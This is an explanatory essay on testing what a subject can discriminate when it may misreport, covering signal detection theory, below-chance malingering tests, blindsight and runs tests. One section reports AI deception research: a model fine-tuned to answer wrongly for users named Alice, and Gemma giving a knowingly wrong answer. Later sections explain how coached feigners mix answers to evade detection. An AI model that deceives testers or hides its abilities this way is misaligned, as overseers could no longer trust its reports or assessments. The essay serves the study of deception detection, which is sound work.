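# How to test what a subject can tell apart when it may misreport on purpose

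## What a behavioural test of classification assumes

In a behavioural test of classification, a tester watches how a subject responds to things to find out which of them it can tell apart. The subject may be a person at an eye clinic, a pigeon pecking at one of two keys, or a language model (an AI system that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it). The tester usually can't observe directly how the subject sorts things, and has to infer it from answers, pecks or choices. This is routine with a willing subject, but becomes difficult when the subject gains from a bad result, as a claimant does who wants compensation for lost sight.

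In a simple test, a tester lays a red card and a green card on a table and asks a man to pick the green one. The tester does this 100 times, choosing at random which card goes on which side, and the man picks green 50 times. Someone guessing would pick green between 40 and 60 times in about 96% of such runs, so 50 is what the tester would expect if the two cards looked the same to the man. But the tester would also expect about 50 from some people who can tell the cards apart, such as someone who deliberately picks at random.

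| How he gets to 50 | Does the colour difference register? | Aim | Belief about the test | Response rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind and honest | No | To do well | The tester wants green | Guess |
| Feigning colour blindness | Yes | To look colour-blind | Colour-blind people get about half right | Mix right and wrong answers |
| Bored | Yes | To get it over with | The result does not matter | Always take the card on the left |
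| Has misunderstood | Yes | To do well | The tester wants the colours by turns | Green, red, green, red |

All four men score about 50, although three of them see the colours perfectly well. Each row combines what the man registers or fails to register, what he wants, what he believes about the test, and his response rule, which is the policy he uses to turn what he registers into an answer. The score depends on all four, but the tester wants to know only the first.

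A laboratory experiment closely matches the second row. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, told students with normal colour vision to fake red/green blindness, then showed them a red and a green rectangle 100 times and asked for the green one. In the plain version of the test, 37 students said afterwards that they had mixed right and wrong answers on purpose. Their total scores barely separated them from 5,000 simulated guessers, reaching 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. When the experimenters then asked for honest answers, all of these students picked green 20 times out of 20.

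A feigner's answers depend on his beliefs about the test as much as on his wish to fail it. If he thinks the tester is looking for correct answers, he will choose the wrong answer every time, but if he suspects the tester is counting wrong answers, he will mix right and wrong ones. The first strategy can be detected, because scoring far below chance requires knowing the right answers. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, used this to catch a theft suspect who was feigning an intellectual disability. When asked which of two sets of coins was worth more, the suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row.

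A subject *discriminates* between two kinds of stimulus when it responds differently to them because something inside it differs between them. Its *internal classification* is broader and covers how its inner states group or separate stimuli, whatever it says about them. Someone may discriminate orange cards from red ones and still group both together against green. A *deliberate misreport* is a response the subject chooses because it will give the tester a false belief about what the subject registers. An *ancillary assumption* is a premise about the subject's aims, or its beliefs about the test, that the tester needs to infer classification from behaviour. An example is "He wants to score well and knows which card I am asking for." With that premise, a score of 50 out of 100 is good evidence that the man cannot see the difference. Opticians rarely state this premise because it is true of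 nearly all their customers.

### Misreports, mistakes and reflexes

Many wrong answers are not attempts to mislead. The subject may believe his answer, which makes it an honest error, or he may be indifferent to what the tester will conclude. A wrong answer can also be a conditioned reflex, which is harder to distinguish from a deliberate misreport because it can mislead the tester very effectively without any aim behind it.

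Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, sort deception into levels. They borrow the scale from animal research in Mitchell and Thompson's *Deception* (1986), a collection on deceit in animals and people. The lowest level is passive deception. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body and cannot stop doing so. In conditioned deception, the behaviour responds to the surroundings, but instinct or training explains it. An opossum plays dead under threat. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. The highest level is tactical deception, in which the deceiver acts because of the effect it expects to have on another's mind. A poker player who bluffs would act differently if he thought differently about his opponent.

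Mitchell's own scale had four levels. *Detecting Animal Deception* (2015) explains that each level includes the features of the one before. Smith and colleagues merge two of the levels, innate and learned reactions, because they see no obvious counterpart to that distinction in a language model.

Only the tactical level meets the definition of a deliberate misreport, and this matters in practice to the tester. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers fine-tuned (trained further, on a smaller set of examples) to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. If only the name triggers the wrong answers, a tester can get the right ones by signing in as Bob. There is no such simple fix for a tactical deceiver. It reacts to what it takes the tester to be doing, so changing the test can also change the deception.

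The two levels can look identical on any single occasion. A change in what the deceiver has reason to believe about its target can separate them. If the dog keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests conditioning. The same method works on the man with the cards. The tester tells him that colour-blind people do surprisingly well on this test because the green card is a little lighter, having made sure that it isn't. If he sees no difference, he will still score around 50. If his score jumps to 85, he could see the colours all along and has been fitting his answers to what he thinks the tester expects. If it stays at 50, the tester has learned little, since the man may not have believed the story.

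A tricky kind of honest error occurs when the circumstances of the test change what the subject believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, a Google model, in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of this and interpreted the result as a real change in its beliefs about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" a mistake rather than a lie. Their main evidence is that telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The inference is reasonable but not safe because, as they acknowledge, a subject that is keeping up a lie will also stand firm under questioning.

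An answer can even be knowingly false without being a deliberate misreport in the sense used here. In another of their trials, a user asked a question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help him build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then added that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Since it disclosed this, Gemma does not seem to have been trying to leave anyone with a false belief.

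Indifference is the easiest of these to test for. If the tester pays the bored man for each green card, his score should rise, but payment will not improve the score of someone who cannot see the difference. If the man is feigning, payment won't reveal that he can tell the cards apart unless it is worth more to him than whatever he hopes to get by failing.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard tool for separating what a subject registers from how ready it is to say so. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out the arithmetic in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

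Suppose a tester plays a faint tone on half of the trials and nothing on the other half, and asks a listener each time whether there was a tone. Each trial produces a value inside the listener, which we can call apparent loudness. This value varies because nerves are noisy and attention drifts, but it is higher on average when there was a tone. The listener says yes whenever the value exceeds a certain level, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the average values with and without a tone, relative to how much the values vary within each kind of trial.

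The tester sees two numbers. The hit rate is the share of tones that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of silences that get one. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked case these are 0.9332 and 0.3085. To recover the sensitivity, the tester converts each rate into a z-score, which is the point on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, that has that share of the curve below it. Here the z-scores are 1.50 and −0.50. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between them:

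d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1.50 − (−0.50) = 2.00

The average tone is therefore two standard deviations above the average silence. The measure of the criterion, c, is minus half the sum of the same two numbers, which gives −0.50. The negative sign means that this listener leans towards yes.

A second listener has the same hearing but wants to seem hard of hearing, so he says yes only when he is very sure. His criterion is two standard deviations higher, which lowers the hit rate to 0.3085 and the false-alarm rate to 0.0062. He denies hearing more than two thirds of the tones, but d′ is still −0.50 − (−2.50) = 2.00. Reluctance of this kind changes only c, which is now +1.50, so it does not distort the measurement of sensitivity.

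Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues (2011) showed in *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity* that people can shift a criterion at will. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013) describe the task in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*. Observers judged whether the middle one of three blobs lay above or below the line through the outer two. When unsure, they guessed in one condition and answered "up" in the other. The second rule shifted the whole curve of answers sideways, but the analysis detected no change in the curve's steepness, which measures how finely the observers could judge.

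A feigner can also lower d′ by answering at random. Suppose that the listener with a d′ of 2.00 tosses a mental coin on half of the trials and answers honestly on the rest. His hit rate becomes about 0.72, his false-alarm rate about 0.40, and his d′ drops to roughly 0.8. If he tosses the coin on every trial, his d′ drops to zero, which Stanislaw and Todorov interpret as an inability to distinguish signal from noise, even though his hearing has not changed. This happens because d′ measures the sensitivity of the whole process from hearing to answering, and a subject can deliberately add noise when he answers. The theory separates out the effect of the criterion, which depends on the subject's motives, but not the effect of this deliberate noise.

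A negative d′ is also possible. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute it to sampling error or to a subject who mixes up yes and no. A listener who hears the tones and deliberately answers backwards would also produce one.

The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if the tone values and the silence values both follow bell curves with the same spread. The tester cannot check this with a plain yes/no test and needs graded answers, such as confidence ratings.

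### Why a difference in the answers is evidence and its absence is not

If the two colours in the card test leave the man in exactly the same inner state, then nothing in him differs between trials with green on the left and trials with green on the right. Whatever his wishes, his beliefs about the test and his response rule, he will make each choice equally often in both kinds of trial. So if his choices do differ between them by more than chance would explain, some inner state of his differs too. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the subject wants, so it applies whether the subject is honest, lying or an animal such as a pigeon.

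The test requires the tester to place the cards at random, so that no plan of the man's can match the placements by accident. It also requires colour to be the only cue that identifies the green card. If that card is also lighter or has a bent corner, or if the tester glances at it, the man still discriminates between the two arrangements, but the tester will be wrong about which cue he is using.

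Vision scientists have relied on a version of this argument for decades. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon trace it to the physiologist Giles Brindley, who called it a linking hypothesis: if two stimuli send physically indistinguishable signals to the brain, the subject's reports of them must be indistinguishable too. So if a person can tell two stimuli apart, the stimuli must have different effects on the brain. The reverse does not follow, because two lights can look the same to a person and still produce different signals in the eye. This happens in some people who lose their colour vision through brain damage while the light-sensitive cells in their eyes still respond differently to different colours. Morgan and colleagues point out that one can infer nothing directly about the state of the brain from equal sensations. Equal answers are even weaker evidence, because they also depend on the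 subject's aims.

Information theory can measure this if we treat each choice the man makes as a message about where the green card was. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) deals with the same problem for a noisy telegraph line, and warns against measuring what gets through by counting correct symbols. If the noise leaves no connection between what was sent and what arrives, half of the symbols will still be correct by luck, as they would be if the receiver tossed a coin. Shannon instead subtracts the uncertainty that remains after the message from the uncertainty before it.

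Before the man points, green is equally likely to be on either side, which is one bit of uncertainty. Say that he is right 80% of the time, and equally often on both sides. Once he has pointed left, green is on the left with probability 0.8, and the uncertainty that remains is

−(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

Each answer has therefore carried about 0.28 bits. Now say that he is right 20% of the time. When he points left, green is on the left with probability 0.2 and on the right with probability 0.8. The sum has the same two terms in the other order, and each answer again carries about 0.28 bits. A tester who bets against this man on every trial will win 80% of the bets. At 50% correct the remaining uncertainty is the full bit, and the answer has carried nothing. (If the man's errors fall more on one side than the other, 80% or 20% correct carries somewhat more than 0.28 bits,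 never less.)

The steps between the man's eye and his finger can lose information about where the card was but can't add any, so he registers at least 0.28 bits. He may register a full bit and leave most of it out of his answers, through carelessness or on purpose. A score of 50% gives a lower bound of zero, which is compatible with perfect eyesight.

Even a result of zero applies only to answers taken one at a time. The man who misunderstood, and picked green and red by turns, scored exactly 50, yet a tester who spots the pattern can work out the position of the green card on every trial. His choices carried a full bit each time, but the total does not reflect it. A short test can also miss a weak dependence in an honest subject. Someone who would be right 55% of the time in the long run will still score between 40 and 60 on more than four out of five runs of 100 trials. A finding of "no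 discrimination" therefore covers only the kinds of dependence that the tester looked for, and only if they were strong enough to detect with that number of trials.

It is therefore much easier to pretend to lack an ability than to pretend to have one. The man can feign colour blindness by ignoring the colours he sees and tossing a coin for each choice. To feign colour vision, a colour-blind man has to make choices that follow a difference he does not register, however hard he tries. His chance of reaching 80 out of 100 by guessing is less than one in a billion, so if he gets there he has found another cue. Gheri, Chopping and Morgan (2008) write in *Synaesthetic colours do not camouflage form in visual search* that "superior performance is impossible to feign".

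Testers can also check for faking with a task that is harder for people who have the ability the subject claims to lack. The Ishihara test uses plates with numerals hidden among coloured dots. Most of the test checks whether the subject can see what people with normal colour vision see, but on one plate the colours act as camouflage, and a colour-deficient person should do better than everybody else. Someone who claims the deficiency therefore has to show that they can read that plate better than people with normal colour vision.

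## Feigned blindness and scores worse than chance

Some people say they cannot see although doctors find nothing wrong with their eyes or brain. Doctors used to call this hysterical blindness. Today, unless they suspected feigning, they would usually diagnose a functional neurological disorder, in which the symptoms are real to the patient but no damage explains them. An honest patient and a feigner both answer "no" when asked whether they can see a lamp. Around 1960, psychologists began giving such patients tasks and recording what they did.

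Brady and Lind (1961), in *Experimental Analysis of Hysterical Blindness*, rewarded a "blind" man for pressing a button 18 to 21 seconds after his previous press, an interval he had to judge without a clock. Once his performance was steady, they added a light that came on when a press would earn the reward. His timing got worse at first, then improved as he started to use the light. It would have stayed the same if the light had not registered. Eventually he said that he could see.

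The early decline is as informative as the later improvement, because the light can disturb the man's timing only if it affects him. As with the coloured cards, the light has to be the only cue. A blind man could use heat from the bulb or a click from the switch. The rewards also have to matter more to the man than appearing blind, or he can ignore the light.

Grosz and Zimmerman (1965) followed up the same man, who was again saying he was blind. They showed him three triangles at a time, one of them upside down, and he had to press the switch for the upside-down one. This is a *forced-choice test*, in which the subject must pick one of a fixed set of answers on every trial. Someone who can't see the triangles will be right about a third of the time. This man was right much less often, which suggests that he was using what he saw to avoid the upside-down triangle. After he learned that blind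 people do better than he had, because they get some answers right by luck, his score rose to about a third.

The rise in score is better evidence of deliberate misreporting than the earlier low score. The subject could have avoided the odd triangle out of habit, but a remark about how blind people perform would not normally change a habit.

Theodor and Mandelcorn (1973), in *Hysterical Blindness*, tested a 16-year-old girl who said she could see only what was straight in front of her. They showed her a bright target either in the middle of her visual field or towards the edge. She was always right about the targets in the middle. Towards the edge, she was right about 30% of the time, though guessing would have made her right about half the time.

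Reluctance to report seeing things could not by itself explain a score of 30%. If a tester shows a light on half of the trials and nothing on the other half, a subject who denies every light is wrong on all the lights and right on all the blanks, and so scores 50%. To score 30%, the subject has to say "yes" more often when there is no light than when there is one. In signal detection theory, this requires a negative d′, which a cautious criterion cannot produce.

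Pankratz, Fausti and Peed (1975) applied the same idea to hearing in *A Forced-Choice Technique to Evaluate Deafness in the Hysterical or Malingering Patient*. ("Malingering" is feigning for an outside gain such as money.) On every trial, a patient who claims to hear nothing has to choose between two alternatives, only one of which goes with a sound. Their patient chose wrongly too often to have been guessing. Clinicians now call this symptom validity testing and have extended it from the senses to memory.

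### How unlikely a low score is

Suppose that a woman who says she is blind goes through 100 trials. On each one a lamp lights up on her left or her right, the tester decides which by tossing a coin, and she must name the side. If the lamp makes no difference to her, each answer has a probability of one half of being right. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. The number of sequences with exactly k right answers is C(100, k), the number of ways to choose k trials out of 100. Her chance of getting k or fewer right is therefore

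P(k or fewer) = [C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, k)] / 2¹⁰⁰

| Right answers out of 100 | Chance of a score this low or lower if the lamp does not register |
|---|---|
| 45 | 18% |
| 40 | 2.8% |
| 35 | 0.2% |
| 30 | 0.004% |

A *below-chance score* is one so low that guessing would rarely produce it. Testers often set the cutoff at a 5% probability, which on 100 trials means 41 or fewer right answers. This cutoff will catch some people who really are blind. If 1,000 blind people took the test, about 28 would get 40 or fewer right by bad luck, and about two would get 35 or fewer.

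The calculation holds even if she doesn't guess at random. She could say "left" every time, or alternate between left and right, and the tester's coin toss would still give each answer an even chance of being right. This is no longer guaranteed if the tester arranges the trials by hand. Tsuji made up the sets of coins for his theft suspect as he went along. In the first two trials the suspect pointed at the set with more coins and was wrong both times. Someone who can count but can't add would have done the same. Tsuji dealt with this by making the set with more coins the right answer in some of the other trials, and the suspect still got them wrong. The probability of ten wrong answers in a row is 1 in 1,024, but only if no simple habit of the suspect's could have matched the way Tsuji chose the coins.

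In a short test, a few right answers can bring a score back within the range expected from guessing. The probability of getting at most one answer right in ten trials by guessing is about 1.1%, but for at most two it is 5.5%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With 20 trials, a suspect can get four right and the probability of scoring that low by guessing is still only 0.6%. Tsuji met a more careful suspect who began with wrong answers and later gave some right ones. He finished with 5 right out of 22, and guessing would produce a score that low or lower about 0.8% of the time.

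Tsuji also suggests offering three sets of coins, two of which count as correct. A guesser then picks the wrong set a third of the time, so the probability of five wrong answers in a row is 0.4%, compared with 3.1% with two sets. He advises against offering "I do not know" as an option because many suspects would choose it every time. In his experience, few suspects keep refusing to answer once the examiner tells them it is okay to be wrong.

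These probabilities are easy to misinterpret as the chance that an impairment is genuine. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes a man who stabbed his girlfriend to death and said he remembered nothing of it. Forensic scientists reconstructed the killing from blood spatter and wounds, and the police kept the results from him and his lawyer. He then answered 20 two-option questions, such as how many stab wounds were in the chest and how many in the neck, and got 14 wrong. Someone with no memory of the event would get at least that many wrong a little under 6% of the time, and Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine.

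That does not follow, because the 6% is the probability of such a score if the amnesia is genuine, and Jelicic treats it as the probability that the amnesia is genuine given the score. Calculating the second probability from the first requires knowing how common feigning is and how often feigners score that low. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 people who claim amnesia are feigning, and that one feigner in five gets 14 or more wrong. Then 100 feigners and about 29 honest people will have such a score, so about 22% of the people with that score are honest. The score is evidence against the man, but it is weaker than Jelicic suggests and does not reach the usual 5% threshold. There was other evidence against his claim. He had taken no alcohol or drugs, he reported a total blank where real amnesia usually leaves fragments, and he scored 32 on a questionnaire about implausible symptoms, on which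 17 already suggests feigning.

The case also shows how hard it is to know what score guessing would produce when the questions have content. A man with no memory of a crime may still think one answer sounds more likely. If the false answers sound better and he picks them 60% of the time, he will get 14 or more out of 20 wrong in a quarter of such tests. To prevent this, the testers first gave 25 questions to ten forensic psychologists and asked them to pick the most plausible answers. They then dropped the five questions whose two options were not equally plausible.

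### What a below-chance score proves

Unless it results from bad luck, a below-chance score on a properly randomised test of sight with no other cues shows that the light registers, just as an above-chance score would. This holds whether the subject is a fraud, a patient with a functional disorder or someone who misunderstood the instructions. The evidence is unusual because a subject feigning blindness provides it by trying to hide that the light registers. Tsuji writes that his test aims to get the examinee to lie.

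Jelicic goes further and claims that only someone who is intentionally giving wrong answers can score below chance. This is usually a reasonable conclusion when the instructions are clear and the right answer is obvious to anyone who can see, but it is a further inference that requires assumptions about what the subject believes. A man who thinks he should point to the *smaller* sum of money will get every answer wrong without intending to mislead anyone. So will someone who mixes up the two response buttons. A tester can check for both mistakes by having the subject explain the task in his own words, or by including a few trials on an ability he doesn't deny having. The girl with tunnel vision, for example, was right every time about targets in the middle of her visual field.

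A subject may avoid the right answer without being aware of it. Patients with hysterical blindness have scored both above and below chance on tests of visual recognition, and psychiatrists have explained this by a separation between what the patient's visual system processes and what the patient is conscious of. The binomial calculation can't rule this out, because a score of 30 out of 100 would look the same whether the patient thought "It's on the left, so I'll say right" or just felt it was on the right.

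Psychiatrists distinguish malingering from factitious disorder by motive. In factitious disorder, a person feigns in order to be a patient and gains nothing else by it. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) adds "compensation neurosis", an unconscious exaggeration of symptoms after a stressful event. The examiner can tell these three apart only from evidence outside the test, such as whether a claim for money is pending and how the person behaves when he thinks no one is watching.

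### Very easy tests and their cut-offs

Few feigners score below chance. In one experiment, researchers gave a two-choice test and six other tests to 105 prison inmates and 108 university students, and asked some of them to fake an impairment. Only 11% of the fakers scored below chance on the two-choice test. To be likely to score that low, a feigner has to give the wrong answer well over half the time. One who deliberately gets 55% of his answers wrong on average will still get more than 40 right on about four out of five 100-trial tests. A feigner who mixes his answers evenly, as the students who faked red/green blindness did, will almost never score below chance.

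Yet the two-choice test was the most sensitive of the seven at telling fakers from honest people. It was the only one on which coached fakers scored differently from uncoached ones. Most fakers scored above chance but much lower than honest people. Clinicians can use that gap if they know how honest people score.

To detect feigned memory problems, examiners need a task that looks difficult but is easy even for people with real brain damage. The best-known example is the Test of Memory Malingering, or TOMM. As Jelicic describes it, the examiner shows 50 line drawings of everyday objects, then presents pairs and asks which drawing in each pair the person has seen before. The examiner does all of this twice, and about 15 minutes later repeats the choices without first showing the 50 drawings again. Recognising a picture is much easier than recalling it, and patients with real memory disorders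 do well. A score below 45 on the second or the last round suggests feigning.

On 50 two-choice items, a score of 18 or lower counts as below chance by the 5% rule. Anyone who recognizes none of the drawings has to guess and, by simple arithmetic, is unlikely to score that low. A cut-off of 45 also flags people who score between 19 and 44, but it is based on the kinds of patients that researchers have already tested. Someone with a rarer or more severe condition may score 40 while doing their best.

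Recent research suggests that honest patients score far above chance. Erdodi (2023), in *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"*, examined the scores of 470 patients from the United States and Canada on the second round of the TOMM and on a similar word-recognition test. None scored below chance on either test, so an examiner who counted only below-chance scores as evidence of feigning would have passed everyone. All 40 patients with dementia scored above chance. More than 95% of the patients who passed all the other tests of effort got a perfect score, and everyone who scored at chance level had failed at least two of those tests.

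Erdodi also examined a cut-off of one error. On either test, this cut-off had a *specificity* of 0.95, meaning that 95% of the patients with valid results on the other tests made no errors. But Erdodi had no independent way of knowing who was feigning, and classified patients by whether they had failed other tests of the same general kind. If some honest patients do badly on all such tests, perhaps because they are exhausted or can't concentrate, this comparison will count their results as invalid and make the cut-off look more accurate than it is.

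A false-positive rate that sounds low can produce many false accusations. According to *A Retrospective Analysis*, researchers have tried to keep this rate at 10% or less, and have accepted that this means missing more feigners. If 250 of 1,000 claimants are feigning, and a cut-off identifies 60% of them with a 10% false-positive rate, then 150 feigners fail the test and so do 75 of the 750 honest claimants. One in three people who fail is honest. If only 100 of the 1,000 are feigning, 60 feigners and 90 honest claimants fail, so most of those who fail are honest.

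Clinicians usually want more than one failed test because honest people sometimes fail one. If two tests each have a false-positive rate of 10% and an honest person's results on them are independent, only 1% of honest people will fail both. But the results may not be independent, since fatigue or poor reading can affect both. Requiring two failures also protects honest people less if the examiner gives many tests and counts failures on any of them.

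*A Retrospective Analysis* covers 1,300 people whom a forensic psychiatry practice in Kentucky had evaluated, mostly for workers' compensation or after head injuries. The researchers counted people as malingering if they failed at least three validity scales, and 317 (24.4%) did. They list twelve scales, several of which come from the same test. If the scales were independent and each had a false-positive rate of 10%, about 11% of honest people would fail three or more, so the rule would be no better than a single scale at avoiding false positives. With a rate of 5% per scale, the figure would be about 2%. The real figure depends on how the scales overlap and how strict each one is, and the study could not estimate it because it had no group of people known to be honest.

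The study also found that people without a college degree were about twice as likely as graduates to count as malingering, and that people with psychiatric diagnoses in three or more categories were more likely to do so than those with fewer. These groups may feign more often, or they may be more likely to fail such tests without feigning. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because the study defined malingering as failing the tests. The researchers think it unlikely that education distorted the results, since the tests are considered valid for anyone who can read, but they also mention a few studies in which older or less educated people more often fell below the cut-offs. They did not separate out people with functional neurological disorder, who may exaggerate or report inconsistently without feigning.

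Jelicic points out that someone who blames his amnesia on a single night's drinking has no reason to do badly on a general memory test. A perfect score on the TOMM would therefore fit his story whether or not it was true. In such cases the examiner has to go back to questions about the event itself.

### Blindsight

People with *blindsight* have lost part of the brain's primary visual cortex, which receives most of the signals from the eyes. They say they see nothing in the affected part of the visual field, yet they can often answer questions about what is there correctly if a tester makes them guess. The most studied patient, known as GY, lost nearly all of this area on the left side of his brain in a traffic accident at age eight. He says he has no vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. When researchers flash a bright spot on that side and ask whether he saw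 it, he almost always says no. But when they ask which way something on that side is moving, he is right nearly 100% of the time under some conditions.

If GY had no visible brain injury and were claiming compensation, these results might look like proof of fraud. Nobody working on blindsight thinks he is lying. Most researchers believe his denials are true and that he can discriminate between stimuli without being aware of them. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that GY is conscious of something faint and strange on his blind side, and says "no" because he has a very cautious criterion for what counts as seeing.

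A cautious criterion can hide most of what an observer registers, as it did for the listener who wanted to seem hard of hearing. An observer with a d′ of 2.00 and a criterion, c, of +2.00 reports only about 16% of lights. If the tester instead shows a light in one of two short intervals and asks which one it was in, the observer doesn't need a criterion. He picks the interval with the stronger signal, and with the same d′ he will be right about 92% of the time. He seems nearly blind in the first test and seems to see quite well in the second, although his sight is the same in both.

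In 1997, Azzopardi and Cowey tested whether this was the whole explanation. They measured the patient's sensitivity separately from his criterion, using the same stimulus in a yes/no task and a forced-choice task. If only the criterion differs between the tasks, the two estimates of sensitivity should agree once the forced-choice estimate is divided by √2, which corrects for the observer having two intervals to compare. The estimates agreed in people with normal vision, but the patient's sensitivity was significantly higher in the forced-choice task. Azzopardi and Cowey concluded that blindsight is unlike normal vision near its limits, and that a shift in criterion could not account for it.

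In their next experiments, reported in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, Azzopardi and Cowey compared static and moving targets and found that the patient GY's criterion did differ between tasks. Phillips puts it at about 2 in the yes/no task and about 0 in the forced-choice task. A difference that large can make someone look blind in one task and sighted in the other even when sensitivity is the same in both. For moving targets, the two measures of sensitivity were related as they would be in a normal observer, so the difference in criterion was enough to explain the results. The discrepancy in sensitivity remained only for static targets.

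Phillips explains the rest with a suggestion that Azzopardi and Cowey made in 2001, that GY's criterion for static targets is unstable. A criterion that moves from trial to trial adds noise to yes/no answers. If it varies as much as the signals do, a true d′ of 2.00 will be measured as 2.00/√2, or about 1.41. The forced-choice task has no such criterion, so its estimate is unaffected. A feigner can cause the same kind of error on purpose by tossing a mental coin. Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY's answers depended on the preceding trials, which gives the idea some support. Phillips adds that the √2 rule does not always hold even for people with normal sight.

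Defenders of the usual view reply that GY can perform equally well on both sides of his visual field and still report seeing things only on the good side. They argue that the difference must therefore lie in awareness. Phillips answers that two people can do equally well in different ways. A colour-blind driver knows that a traffic light means stop because the top lamp is lit, while another driver may go by the colour. Phillips also cites experiments on people with normal sight in which a second figure (a mask) follows a brief target. People can sometimes detect the target because the mask looks dimmer or seems to expand, but they will still honestly say that they did not see the target, because they take the question to be about a separate object and they never saw one.

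Phillips makes a good case that criteria explain more of blindsight than most researchers have assumed, although his account of static targets relies heavily on an unstable criterion, for which there is limited direct evidence. On the usual view, GY's denials are true, while Phillips thinks they reflect a strict standard for the word "see". Which view is right matters little to a tester who suspects deceit, because neither requires any wish to mislead. A patient who denies seeing something and then responds to it correctly is therefore not necessarily lying.

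GY can even score below chance without meaning to. In a 2008 experiment that Phillips discusses, Persaud and Cowey showed him a striped patch in the upper or lower part of his visual field and asked him to name the place where it was *not*. As the contrast of the patch increased, he got better at this on his good side and worse on his blind side. At high contrast on his blind side, he was right only 38% of the time and named the place where the patch was the other 62%. When asked to name the place where it was, he did so about as often, 64% of the time.

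Persaud and Cowey took this as proof that the information was unconscious, since he would otherwise have used it to avoid the patch. Phillips thinks GY may have followed a sensible rule of choosing the place with the stronger signal unless he actually saw the patch, in which case he would choose the other one. With a criterion as strict as his, the exception would hardly ever apply. On both accounts GY was trying to answer correctly, but the patch registered and pulled him towards the wrong answer. A tester who knew only his 38% score could not have distinguished him from a feigner.

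## Feigned colour blindness and answers made to look random

To catch a feigner who mixes right and wrong answers, a tester has to look beyond the total score, for example at the order of the answers. Orthey and colleagues designed their experiment on feigned red/green blindness with such feigners in mind.

The experimenters told 84 students that red and green both look grey to someone with the condition, using a sheet made to look like a Wikipedia entry. They also warned the students that several tests would check whether their colour blindness was genuine. The students first wrote a short statement about how colour blindness had affected their lives, then looked at three Ishihara plates. Both tasks served only to make the examination convincing, and the experimenters recorded nothing from them. The 100 trials with a red and a green rectangle followed.

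### What feigners think the test detects

*Strategy and Misdirection in Forced Choice Memory Performance Testing in Deception Detection* (2017) sorts the rules people use to answer forced-choice tests into levels, treating the test as their opponent in a game. The idea comes from cognitive hierarchy theory, which ranks players by how far they anticipate their opponents' strategies.

| Level | What the feigner thinks gives people away | Response rule | Likely score out of 100 | Share of feigners |
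|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no view | Follow the instructions and pick green | Near 100 | Under 5% |
| 1 | Right answers | Pick red | Far below 50 | About 40% |
| 2 | Too many wrong answers | Mix red and green | About 50 | 45–50% |

The shares come from earlier experiments in which people hid what they knew about a staged event. A below-chance score exposes only Level 1 feigners, who avoid the right answer. In *Response strategies of instructed malingerers during forced choice testing*, Orthey (2019) sees two ways to catch more feigners. The tester can get more of them to avoid the right answer, or find a measure that detects deliberate mixing of right and wrong answers.

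If a feigner's level depends on his beliefs, telling him how the test works should raise it. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2018), in *Resistance to coaching in forced-choice testing*, tested this on students who had searched a terrorist's apartment in virtual reality and then had to deny having been there. For each of 20 questions about the apartment, the students chose between two pictures. Of 25 who knew nothing about the test, two complied, ten avoided the right answers and 13 mixed right and wrong answers. Another 26 first read a warning, supposedly from their lawyer, that the police identify liars by their wrong answers and that innocent people score at chance. All 26 mixed right and wrong answers. The total score detected 12 uncoached students but only two coached ones.

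Three of those 12 said they had been mixing. They may have thought of it too late, after a string of wrong answers.

The warning in the colour experiment seems to have worked in a similar way. Five students ignored the instructions, and only six of the other 79 reported doing anything except mixing. The experimenters dropped these 11 and analysed the remaining 73. The two colours stayed the same on every trial for 37 of them, and were sometimes vivid and sometimes faint for the other 36.

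### Switching too often

A subject who gets three of six answers right might switch between right and wrong once (right, right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong) or five times (right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong). The *runs test* distinguishes these patterns by counting runs, which are unbroken strings of right or wrong answers. There is always one more run than there are switches. A guesser switches about 50% of the time. People who try to invent a random sequence switch about 60% of the time, according to the research that Orthey and colleagues cite.

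This difference is hard to see in a short test. With n trials, there are n − 1 places where a switch can occur. A guesser switches at half of them on average, with a standard deviation of ½√(n − 1). Someone who switches at 60% of them is above the guesser's average by

0.1(n − 1) / ½√(n − 1) = 0.2√(n − 1) standard deviations.

| Trials | Average switches, guesser | Average switches at a 60% rate | Difference in standard deviations |
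|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 29.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 59.4 | 2.0 |

On 20 trials, a cut-off of 14 switches would wrongly flag about 3% of guessers and catch 16% of people who switch at the 60% rate. On 100 trials, a cut-off of 59 would have nearly the same false-alarm rate and catch about 57%. The runs test did badly in two earlier experiments, catching 21% of coached liars in one and nobody in the other, and Orthey and colleagues think test length explains why.

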